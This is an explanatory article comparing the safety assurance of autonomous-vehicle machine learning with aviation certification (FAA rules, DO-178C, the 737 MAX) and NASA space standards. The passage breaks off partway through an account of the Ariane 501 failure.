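# Is "good enough" AI acceptable in safety-critical systems? Aerospace assurance standards and autonomous vehicles

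## What does "good enough" mean when a failure can kill?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, such as aircraft flight controls, railway signals or car brakes. For decades, engineers wrote the rules in these systems' software by hand. In machine learning (ML), they instead fit a model to data, and the fitting determines how the model behaves. Driverless cars depend on ML because nobody has managed to write rules that reliably identify pedestrians in camera images. Aviation regulators and space agencies expect evidence about very rare failures before anything flies, and they are still deciding where to allow ML.

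An ML system can perform very well on average and still fail in unusual conditions. How much this matters depends partly on what "perform" means, and people use the word for several quantities.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A hand-written braking rule might make a car brake when the gap to the car ahead falls below a set distance at a given speed. An engineer can read that rule, test values on either side of the limit, and trace it back to the requirement it serves. A learned detector has no such rule to inspect. It uses millions of numerical weights to turn the pixels of an image into a list of objects. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs match examples that people have labelled. No single weight stands for "cyclist", and reading all of them would not tell an engineer what the detector will do with a new image.

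Bloomfield and Rushby have long worked on assurance, which means justifying confidence in critical systems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they argue that showing ordinary software meets its specification depends largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. So developers instead run the model on labelled examples kept out of training (the test data) and count how often it is right.

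The resulting figure is an average over the cases in the test, and common cases dominate it. Suppose a test set holds 100,000 images, of which 100 show an overturned lorry. A detector that misses every overturned lorry and gets everything else right scores 99.9%, the same as a detector whose 100 mistakes fall at random across the whole set, though the two would behave very differently on the road. A kind of scene that is missing from the test set has no effect on the score. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, point out that common situations also dominate the data that developers use to train automated vehicles, so training favours routine conditions.

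### Errors, failures and harm

A discussion of safety needs three measures: accuracy per decision, failures per hour or per mile, and the harm each failure does. A failure here is something that happens to the vehicle, such as a collision. A car could score poorly on individual camera frames and still have few collisions. It could also have few collisions but cause severe harm when they happen.

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, severity and risk. A *hazard* is a circumstance in which the system and its surroundings together could lead to harm. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, grades it from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal). *Risk* combines severity with likelihood.

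A recent case shows why the definition should include the surroundings. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo says the vehicle detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, and drove on. The vehicle would have passed a test of flood detection. The hazard arose because the flooded road was a fast one and the vehicle slowed for the water without stopping.

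Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, worked out how the measures connect. In their model a collision needs two things at once: an error in perception (the part of the system that detects and locates objects) and a traffic situation in which that error is dangerous. Missing the car ahead does no harm if that car is pulling away. So:

collisions per hour = perception errors per hour × share of time in a dangerous situation

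They calculate this separately for missed objects and for false alarms, then add the results. The mean time between failures, the MTBF of the title, is one divided by the total. Using drone recordings of German motorways, they found that cars spend about a fifth of their time in situations where failing to detect the vehicle ahead could cause a collision. Human drivers there have a severe collision roughly once in 100,000 hours. To match them, an automated car could have a severe perception miss, one capable of causing serious or fatal injury, no more than once in about 20,000 hours, or 720 million camera frames at ten frames a second.

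### A detector that is right 99.9% of the time

A detector that processes ten frames a second and is right on 99.9% of them will get about 36 of the 36,000 frames in an hour wrong. A car that uses this detector need not crash as a result.

The reason is that the rest of the software does not act on single frames. A component called a tracker keeps a record of each object and carries it over short gaps. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, give the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their tracker drops the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash, so a crash takes 14 misses in a row, or 1.4 seconds at ten frames a second. If the detector's errors were independent, the chance of 14 misses in a row from any given frame would be 0.001¹⁴, or 10⁻⁴², which is so small that it would practically never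 happen.

If the same 36 errors occur in a row, the detector misses the stopped vehicle for 3.6 seconds, and the car crashes less than halfway through that time. The score for the hour is still 99.9%. Even a detector whose only fault was one 14-frame lapse every hundred hours, which would be right on 99.9996% of frames, would cause a crash whenever the lapse came just before the car reached a stopped vehicle. Oboril and colleagues concede that their model has this weakness, since it counts every frame as a new situation. In 1,000 frames, one miss lasting 500 frames and a hundred misses of five frames each give the same error rate.

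Experimental evidence supports the difference. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) connected a driving simulator to Apollo, an open-source driving system, and made the perceived objects vanish at random for periods of varying length. The simulated car had to follow another vehicle to a red light. Detecting the vehicle ahead more often increased the rate of collision-free runs only until it was detected in about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps in detection mattered far more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

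Brief errors can still be dangerous if they happen often. The same team simulated a pedestrian crossing the car's path. The simulated perception system detected the pedestrian in every frame, but at random moments it lost the link to its earlier detections and treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of such a loss approached one in two, the software could not work out the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that the paths would cross, and did not brake. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on arguing for the safety of perception components, gives a similar example, in which repeated small errors in an oncoming vehicle's position lead to a wrong speed estimate and then a dangerous left turn. The danger depends on the pattern of errors over time and on what the vehicle is trying to do, neither of which is captured by a single percentage.

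A figure of 99.9% is also generous for a research detector working alone. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a standard detector that uses only LiDAR (laser ranging). In 15.25% of test frames, it missed at least one road user, or misplaced one by more than three metres, within a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The planning software gets no signal when the detector misses something. The team built a monitor that could catch 95% of the bad frames, but only by raising false alarms on about 76% of the good ones. Commercial vehicles combine cameras, LiDAR and radar and should do much better, so the 15.25% figure is weak evidence about any robotaxi on the road. But it shows how far a respectable component can be from the numbers in the previous section.

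Oboril and colleagues report a result closer to the worked example. They ran another LiDAR detector on 25,200 recorded frames and found severe misses in 17, so more than 99.9% of frames were free of a severe miss. Using this result in their model, and assuming as a worst case that every missed vehicle was standing still, they estimated one severe collision about every 25 minutes. They used an academic detector for illustration and expect real systems to be significantly better. The 17 frames occurred in three clusters.

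### Why errors arrive together

Errors cluster because the scene causes them. Consecutive frames show nearly the same thing, so whatever made the detector fail in one frame is usually still there in the next, and it will also be there for the next car running the same software.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle, so that it lay across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A Waymo car mispredicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate things fail together. Human drivers also make many mistakes, but one driver's inattention does not make the driver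 behind inattentive.

Roadworks have produced larger clusters. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed five occasions on 19 April 2026 when its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and seven cars that entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo updated the software in June, but this evidently did not fix the problem, because at the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

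Clustering also undermines the multiplication in Oboril and colleagues' model. They treat perception errors and dangerous traffic situations as independent, which is often reasonable. It was not reasonable for the towed pickup, because the object that caused the prediction error was also the object in the way.

### Edge cases and the limits of operation

An *edge case* is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary ones, that a system's design or training data did not cover well. Some writers use the term only for a single extreme, such as very low visibility, and call the combinations "corner cases", but Rahmani and colleagues note that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. They also quote the safety researcher Philip Koopman and colleagues, who say that "rare" is relative and covers whatever will happen often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem. For example,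 a fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet a once-in-40,000-hours situation about once a day.

One defence is to limit where and when the system drives. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which it is meant to work. After the flood incident, Waymo narrowed its ODD as an interim remedy, using weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving where and when they were likely to meet a flooded fast road. The boundary is hard to draw. When Salvi and colleagues derived an ODD for an off-the-shelf camera detector from its recorded errors, it included snow in daylight but excluded certain clear nights on city streets because the images were too dark and low in contrast. A boundary also helps only against conditions that somebody thought to specify, and the towed pickup was on an ordinary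 road in Phoenix.

How much this matters also depends on who is driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the standard source for the levels of automation, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarises them. At Levels 0 to 2, the human drives and monitors the road while the system assists. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

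With driver assistance, a 3.6-second lapse leads to a crash only if the supervising human fails to catch it, so the safety record reflects both the person and the software. In a vehicle with no driver, the software must handle the situation itself or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Good results from a supervised system are therefore weak evidence that the same software is safe driving alone.

### Two positions

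One answer is that an automated system should go into use once it does less harm than the average human driver. People are dangerous drivers, and each year spent waiting for something better leads to more injuries. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving, which Oboril and colleagues quote, said that licensing requires "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission made this a requirement, and this answer goes further by treating it as enough.

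The opposing position is that a safety-critical system must also come with evidence that its developers understand its rare failures and have put a limit on them. Bloomfield and Rushby, who argue along these lines, distinguish how safe a system is judged to be from how confident anyone can be in that judgement, and hold that the usual tests of ML components give very low confidence. In their view, moving from everyday to critical reliability requires different methods of development and justification, not just more effort with the old ones.

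The two sides can disagree about the same event. Someone who judges safety by the average would weigh the Phoenix pickup incident, two minor collisions without injury, against more than ten million driverless miles, and would note that Waymo began sending out a fix nine days later. Someone who wants rare failures bounded would reply that the fault had not shown up in those miles, that the second car repeated the first one's mistake within minutes, and that the lack of injuries was partly luck.

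## How does aviation decide that a system is safe enough to fly?

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, a regulator has to approve the design, a step called type certification. The manufacturer must show that dangerous failures will be rare, some of them so rare that nobody expects to see one during flight tests.

For large aircraft in the United States, the central rule is section 25.1309 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations. Its current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and closely matches the European rule. The rule is about a page long, so the FAA also publishes guidance on how to comply, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Manufacturers usually also follow two SAE guides, ARP4754B on developing aircraft and their systems and ARP4761A on assessing their safety. None of this guidance is compulsory, and a manufacturer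 may propose another method.

The FAA certifies only whole aircraft, engines and propellers, not software by itself. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) attributes this to the many hazards that come from unforeseen interactions between systems that were supposed to be separate.

Automatic landing, or autoland, is a good example of how the process works. It flies the last part of the approach, raises the nose just before touchdown and keeps the aircraft on the runway, even in fog too thick for the pilots to land by eye. The design and failure rates below are simplified for illustration and are not those of a real aircraft.

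### Asking what happens if it fails

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the system does, then ask what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. They do this before settling the design because the answers determine how safe the design has to be.

If autoland disconnects at 1,000 feet and sounds a warning, the pilots climb away and try again, which adds a little to their workload. If it disconnects in fog a few feet above the runway, they have a second or two to react, and a heavy landing could injure people. If it steers the aircraft into the ground beside the runway while the instruments show nothing wrong, it could kill everyone aboard. Rushby notes that a system that does the wrong thing is often more dangerous than one that stops.

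Each of these outcomes is a *failure condition*, an effect on the aircraft or its occupants caused by one or more failures. Engineers assign each condition a severity class, which determines how often it may occur. The FAA's classes and limits are as follows.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed likelihood | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | None |
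| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; a crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

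The limits are approximate because data on component failures are seldom precise. For the two strictest limits, the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit. For minor failure conditions, it does not require a calculation.

Two further rules stop a manufacturer from making autoland look safer than it is. First, the FAA does not normally let the manufacturer multiply the chance of a failure by the chance of thick fog, which is small at most airports. If the aircraft is designed to land in fog, the calculation must assume that the fog is there. Second, the manufacturer may not average a risk that exists only during landing over the whole flight, which would make the risk look ten times smaller on a ten-hour flight. The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to each landing.

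### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA's history of the rule, the British regulator estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. It concluded that systems should cause a severe accident no more than once in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check that total was impractical. So the regulator assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

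10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Rushby derives the same number another way. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours in total. If the type has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and none is to occur in that time, each must have a rate of about one per billion hours.

Both derivations rest on rough assumptions, and the second uses a fleet that is small by modern standards. If 5,000 aircraft of one type flew as much and for as long as the aircraft in that derivation, they would accumulate about 500 million hours. With a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, there would be about 50 catastrophes. Real fleets have far fewer, so most failure conditions must be well below the limit, or there must be fewer than a hundred of them.

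The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, and with the other methods described below, have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not treat the one-in-a-billion figure as a target for the accident rate, and it warns that a calculated probability that low is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

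Under a separate rule, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA would reject a design in which one jammed valve could bring down the aircraft, even if the supplier could prove that the valve jams only once in a trillion hours. Engineers have to assume that any one part will fail on any flight and show that the aircraft survives. This protects passengers when an estimated probability turns out to be wrong. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree will not occur, but it does not let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for this exception.

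Because of this rule, autoland needs more than one channel, each with its own sensors, computer and power supply. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that two channels both fail in a given hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is well below the limit. But if two channels disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong. A third channel lets the system use the result that the majority agree on.

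As with consecutive camera frames, the multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If one channel failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other channel, both will fail together about once in ten million hours, a hundred times too often. The FAA's definition of a "single failure" therefore includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent.

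Engineers therefore spend much of the safety assessment looking for hidden links between faults. They work down from the catastrophe to the combinations of faults that could cause it (a fault tree), and up from each component's possible faults to their effects. They also check whether equipment in the same part of the aircraft could be damaged together, whether a burst tyre or a bird strike could cut both channels' wiring, and whether a shared design or maintenance mistake could make both channels fail.

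A backup is also useless if it has failed without anyone noticing. The 2024 revision tightened the rules on such hidden failures. If two failures together could cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must first show that adding further protection is impractical. The chance that the hidden failure is present must then be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the remaining risk of catastrophe once it is present must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour. Just meeting both caps would give a combined risk of about 1 in 100 million per hour, so at least one figure must be below its cap to reach one in a billion. Any inspections needed to keep a failure from staying hidden too long become a mandatory part of the aircraft's maintenance.

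### Software gets a level instead of a failure rate

All the autoland channels may run the same software, in which case one programming mistake could affect them all at once. Nobody can look up a failure rate for that mistake. Records from thousands of valves show how quickly a valve wears out, but software does not wear out. A mistake is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs arrive. In a tutorial for software engineers and regulators, Hayhurst (2001) notes that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software. Testing cannot supply the failure rate either. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby compares perhaps 100,000 hours of testing with about a billion hours in service.

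So aviation doesn't assign software a failure probability and relies instead on the rigour of its development. This is called *development assurance*, which means planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and code. The amount of work depends on how bad a failure would be.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw) describes how the documents fit together. Engineers first classify the failure conditions in a safety assessment under ARP4761A. They use ARP4754B to turn the results into system requirements and to assign each part a development assurance level (DAL), from A to E. They then develop software under DO-178C and complex electronic hardware under DO-254. Autoland software that could steer an aircraft into the ground would normally be Level A.

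| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | Every requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

Each level from C upwards also includes the testing required at the levels below it, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. An objective is something the developer must achieve, such as showing that the code complies with the design. The standard mostly allows the developer to choose the method. Some objectives must be met "with independence", which means that someone other than the author of the work must check it, according to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*.

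Level A adds few objectives to those of Level B. In the previous edition, DO-178B, Rushby counts 66 at Level A and 65 at Level B. The extra one is the test criterion in the first row of the table. Level A also requires more of the work to be checked independently.

This whole process requires traceability. For example, if autoland is required to start raising the nose at 50 feet, the developer must be able to trace that requirement through the detailed design to the lines of code that implement it, and to the tests that check it. The developer must also be able to trace the code back to a requirement, because code without one could do something nobody intended.

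For the same reason, engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Tests written from the code would not reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot. If some code never runs during the tests, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

### Testing a decision with three conditions

The criterion for Level A is *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay fixed.

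Suppose autoland should sound a warning when either of two channels reports a fault, but only while autoland is engaged. Let A mean "channel 1 reports a fault", B "channel 2 reports a fault" and C "autoland is engaged". The decision is then:

warning = (A or B) and C

There are eight combinations of true and false. Four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A | B | C | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
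| 1 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | False | True | No |
| 3 | False | True | True | Yes |
| 4 | True | False | False | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 do for C.

Level B would require only that the decision be true in one test and false in another, and tests 1 and 2 achieve that. But if the programmer left out B and C, so that the warning depended on channel 1 alone, the faulty program would still pass both tests. Test 3 would expose the missing B, and test 4 the missing C.

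MC/DC generally requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst cites a survey of Level A software from five airborne units in which about four-fifths of the logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

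MC/DC cannot show that the requirement was right. If the engineers left out a situation that should trigger a warning, software that gives no warning in that situation will still pass the tests.

### Does the rigour produce the reliability?

The safety targets are rates of failure, such as one in a billion hours, but the software objectives are about correctness, and a higher level requires only more evidence of it. It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should produce a particular rate of failure. Rushby, who thinks the system works rather well, calls this gap a conundrum and says the question has received little attention.

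He suggests a way to connect the two. Software with no dangerous faults will never cause a dangerous failure, so more work on correctness can raise the probability that the software is perfect in this sense. In a simplified form:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that imperfect software fails

Aircraft certification in effect sets the second factor to one by assuming that imperfect software will fail. The first factor then has to be about one in a billion, and Rushby doubts that DO-178B came close to that. Software had contributed to several incidents and to one accident with serious injuries, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He therefore guesses that the true failure rate of recent software might be around one in ten million hours, or worse. This rough estimate is a hundred times worse than the target.

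The main reply is aviation's service history. When Rushby wrote in 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Terrain warning systems had largely eliminated accidents in which crews flew sound aircraft into the ground, which had previously caused half of all aviation deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby later reviewed the record and found no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to build a system to its specification. The accidents came from wrong requirements or missed hazards earlier in development.

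This is good evidence that aviation's approach works as a whole, but much weaker evidence that DO-178C is the reason. Rushby lists other possible explanations: a few experienced companies, designs that change slowly, aircraft makers who work closely with their suppliers, and thorough accident investigations. He worried that the industry was outsourcing software to firms without the same safety culture, which would be a harder test of the standard. The approach also needs written requirements and a design that people can inspect, and a learned model largely lacks both.

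### Approval and life in service

At the start of a project, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on which rules apply, add special conditions for novel features, and decide how the manufacturer will show compliance. For autoland, the evidence would include the hazard assessment, fault trees, software records, and simulator and flight tests.

The FAA does not have enough staff to check all of this itself, so it authorises manufacturers' engineers to do much of the checking on its behalf, including reviews at set stages of software development. Rushby concedes that this looks like letting companies police themselves. The argument in its favour is that an insider may know the system better than any outside reviewer could, and that many more people can do the checking.

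Scrutiny continues after approval. Airlines must carry out mandatory inspections, investigators look into accidents and serious incidents, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet. If a manufacturer modifies the aircraft, it must at least determine how the change affects the existing safety assessment.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly.

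The software function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators told the victims' families this made MCAS vulnerable to a sensor fault.

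The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, covers the Lion Air crash. Extracts quoted by AirInsight, an aviation news site, show that Boeing's functional hazard assessment classed unintended MCAS movement as "Major" in normal flight. During development, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on its commands to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement.

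Much of what went wrong followed from that classification. A major failure condition may occur about once in 100,000 hours, and the rule that no single failure may cause a failure condition applies only to catastrophic ones, so a design that relied on one sensor could pass. The lower class also required less analysis. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing therefore did not test the full 2.5 degrees of movement, or repeated false activations, in a flight simulator.

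The classification in turn depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer and did not understand what was happening. Their manuals did not mention MCAS. KNKT concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong once MCAS activated repeatedly, and were inconsistent with the "Major" class. Boeing had chosen a low class because it expected pilots to cope, and because the class was low, it did not run the simulator tests that might have shown otherwise.

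Maintenance errors contributed to the crash along with Boeing's design. Malaysiakini reported that a repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated the sensor, and that there were strong signs Lion Air's maintenance staff had not tested it when they installed it. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate, although the company disputed the agency's findings. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight, but nobody fixed it because the defect entry was incomplete. These lapses explain the sensor's false reading, but the single-failure principle exists so that one false reading cannot destroy an aircraft, whatever its cause.

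The FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, did not catch the problem either. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expansion of MCAS, but that key engineers responsible for approving the system's safety said they did not.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it. They also train for such a failure in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened control over the company employees who check designs for the FAA. The law also required clearer documentation of failures and of how long pilots need to respond to them.

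The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out that instruction on documentation. Where a design depends on the crew, the manufacturer should check that pilots will recognise the problem and can act in time, and should consider what happens if they act late or not at all. Most of the 2024 rule itself, however, came from 2010 recommendations on hidden failures.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the MAX crashes a typical but egregious example of failing to deal with hazards before the software is checked. On that view, the principles were sound but Boeing and the FAA applied them badly. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. A more critical reading is that one early judgement can relax so many later checks that the process needs stronger protection against getting it wrong. The 2024 guidance adds some protection, but part of the weakness remains. The FAA still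 considers it infeasible to put a probability on pilot error, so the safety analysis may assume that a crew will handle a failure successfully if specialists judge that the crew can recognise it and respond without excessive workload.

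## How does space engineering assure systems that cannot be repaired?

Aviation's rules rely on large fleets, regular inspections and the power to ground a dangerous type of aircraft. Space agencies have very little of this. They may build a single Mars rover, or launch a particular capsule once or twice a year, and after launch usually nobody can reach the spacecraft to replace a part. Engineers can often send new software, but only to a craft that still works well enough to receive it.

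Spacecraft fly so few times that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* puts the space shuttle's risk of losing its crew at 1 in 90 per flight. A spacecraft that dangerous would still have about one chance in three of flying 100 times without losing a crew. Space agencies therefore rely mostly on analysis and ground tests to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they accept much less risk when people are aboard.

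### One in 270

When NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, it required a "loss of crew" risk of no more than 1 in 270. *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements* describes this risk as the chance of an accident that kills or seriously injures a crew member during a 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry.

According to an interview published by Boing Boing (2011), ascent and re-entry also had their own limits of 1 in 500 each, so that a company could not use a very safe launch to excuse a riskier descent. Micrometeorites and debris, which can damage the heat shield during months in orbit, raised the overall risk. A capsule that only just met both limits would already have a combined risk of 1 in 250, so it would have to beat at least one of them.

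If an airliner's hundred catastrophic failure conditions were all at the FAA's limit, the chance of one occurring on a ten-hour flight would be about one in a million. The risk NASA allows for a station mission is almost 4,000 times as high, although it covers a much longer trip and includes dangers other than equipment failure.

NASA's safety panel doubted at first that either company would reach 1 in 270. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pressed NASA to decide before certifying the capsules how it would determine its tolerance for this risk. NASA then judged that Boeing had met the requirement in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020.

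### Rules for carrying people

Human rating is NASA's process for certifying that a spacecraft can carry a crew. NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), known as NPR 8705.2, sets out the procedure. The detailed engineering rules used to be in the same document, but NASA (2023) moved them unchanged into a separate standard, *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating*. NASA's Administrator grants the certificate, which covers only the missions the project has defined.

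Like the FAA, NASA starts from the principle that one failure must not cause a catastrophe, but it makes more exceptions. A spacecraft cannot carry a spare hull, so the primary structure and the walls of pressure vessels are exempt if engineers control the danger with approved safety margins. Other exemptions need agreement from the director of the Johnson Space Center, who accepts the risk on the crew's behalf, and from technical authorities funded independently of the project. NASA also warns that extra backups add mass and complexity, which can make the whole system less safe.

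A launch escape system does not count towards failure tolerance because, although it may save the crew from an exploding rocket, it does not prevent the explosion. The spacecraft must also survive at least one accidental action by an operator, even when something else has already failed.

Under the standard, a low calculated risk is only part of the case for safety, because the calculation rests on assumptions. Identical backups also call for caution, because unexpected conditions can make them all fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure. Some NASA engineers want more detail. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) criticizes the human-rating rules for offering little guidance on designing the electronics that control a crewed vehicle.

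### Software classes and independent checks

NASA sorts its software into six classes under directive NPR 7150.2. Projects in the higher classes must meet more requirements, and meet them more rigorously. NASA's software engineering handbook gives these definitions and examples.

| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human spaceflight | Orion, commercial crew capsules |
| B | Spacecraft without a crew; large NASA aircraft | Perseverance rover's mission, James Webb Space Telescope |
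| C | Mission support, minor instruments, major test facilities | CubeSats, wind tunnels |
| D | Basic research and engineering tools | Design software |
| E | Exploring a design concept | Early prototypes |
| F | Business and office computing | Payroll |

Unlike aviation's assurance levels, NASA's classes also reflect how much the agency has invested in a system and how important the system is to its programmes. NASA could not replace the Webb telescope quickly, yet the telescope's software is one class below a crewed capsule's. A proposal to hold cars to "aerospace standards" therefore needs to specify which standard, because airliners, crewed capsules and robotic probes must meet different ones.

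A separate hazard analysis determines whether software is safety-critical. Safety-critical software must be Class D or higher. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (NASA-STD-8739.8B, 2022) sets out the checks on it, which for selected projects include independent verification and validation. Verification checks whether developers built the software correctly, and validation checks whether they built the right software. The reviewers must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. They usually come from NASA's own verification and validation facility, so they are independent of the project but not of the agency.

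The reviewers cannot examine everything, so they concentrate on the software most likely to contain a dangerous mistake. They must independently test every software requirement linked to a hazard. NASA also expects projects to verify reused software as thoroughly as new software and to consider whether redundant computers running the same program could fail together.

Europe has a parallel set of rules from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort by the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry. ECSS-E-ST-40 covers software engineering and ECSS-Q-ST-80 covers software quality. The safety standard, ECSS-Q-ST-40C (ECSS, 2009), covers severity, failure tolerance and probability targets, with separate provisions for human spaceflight.

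### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had no purpose after liftoff.

The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure its movement and calculate which way it is pointing. The units had identical hardware and software, and their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One was active while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

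Before launch, this software aligned each unit by working out which way was down and which way was north while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4, the alignment routine kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. This let controllers stop the countdown in its last seconds and restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

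The failure then unfolded as follows.

1. The alignment routine was still running after lift-off. It calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, which built up much faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4.
2. The software tried to convert this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, as BTW Media explains. A signed 16-bit integer cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
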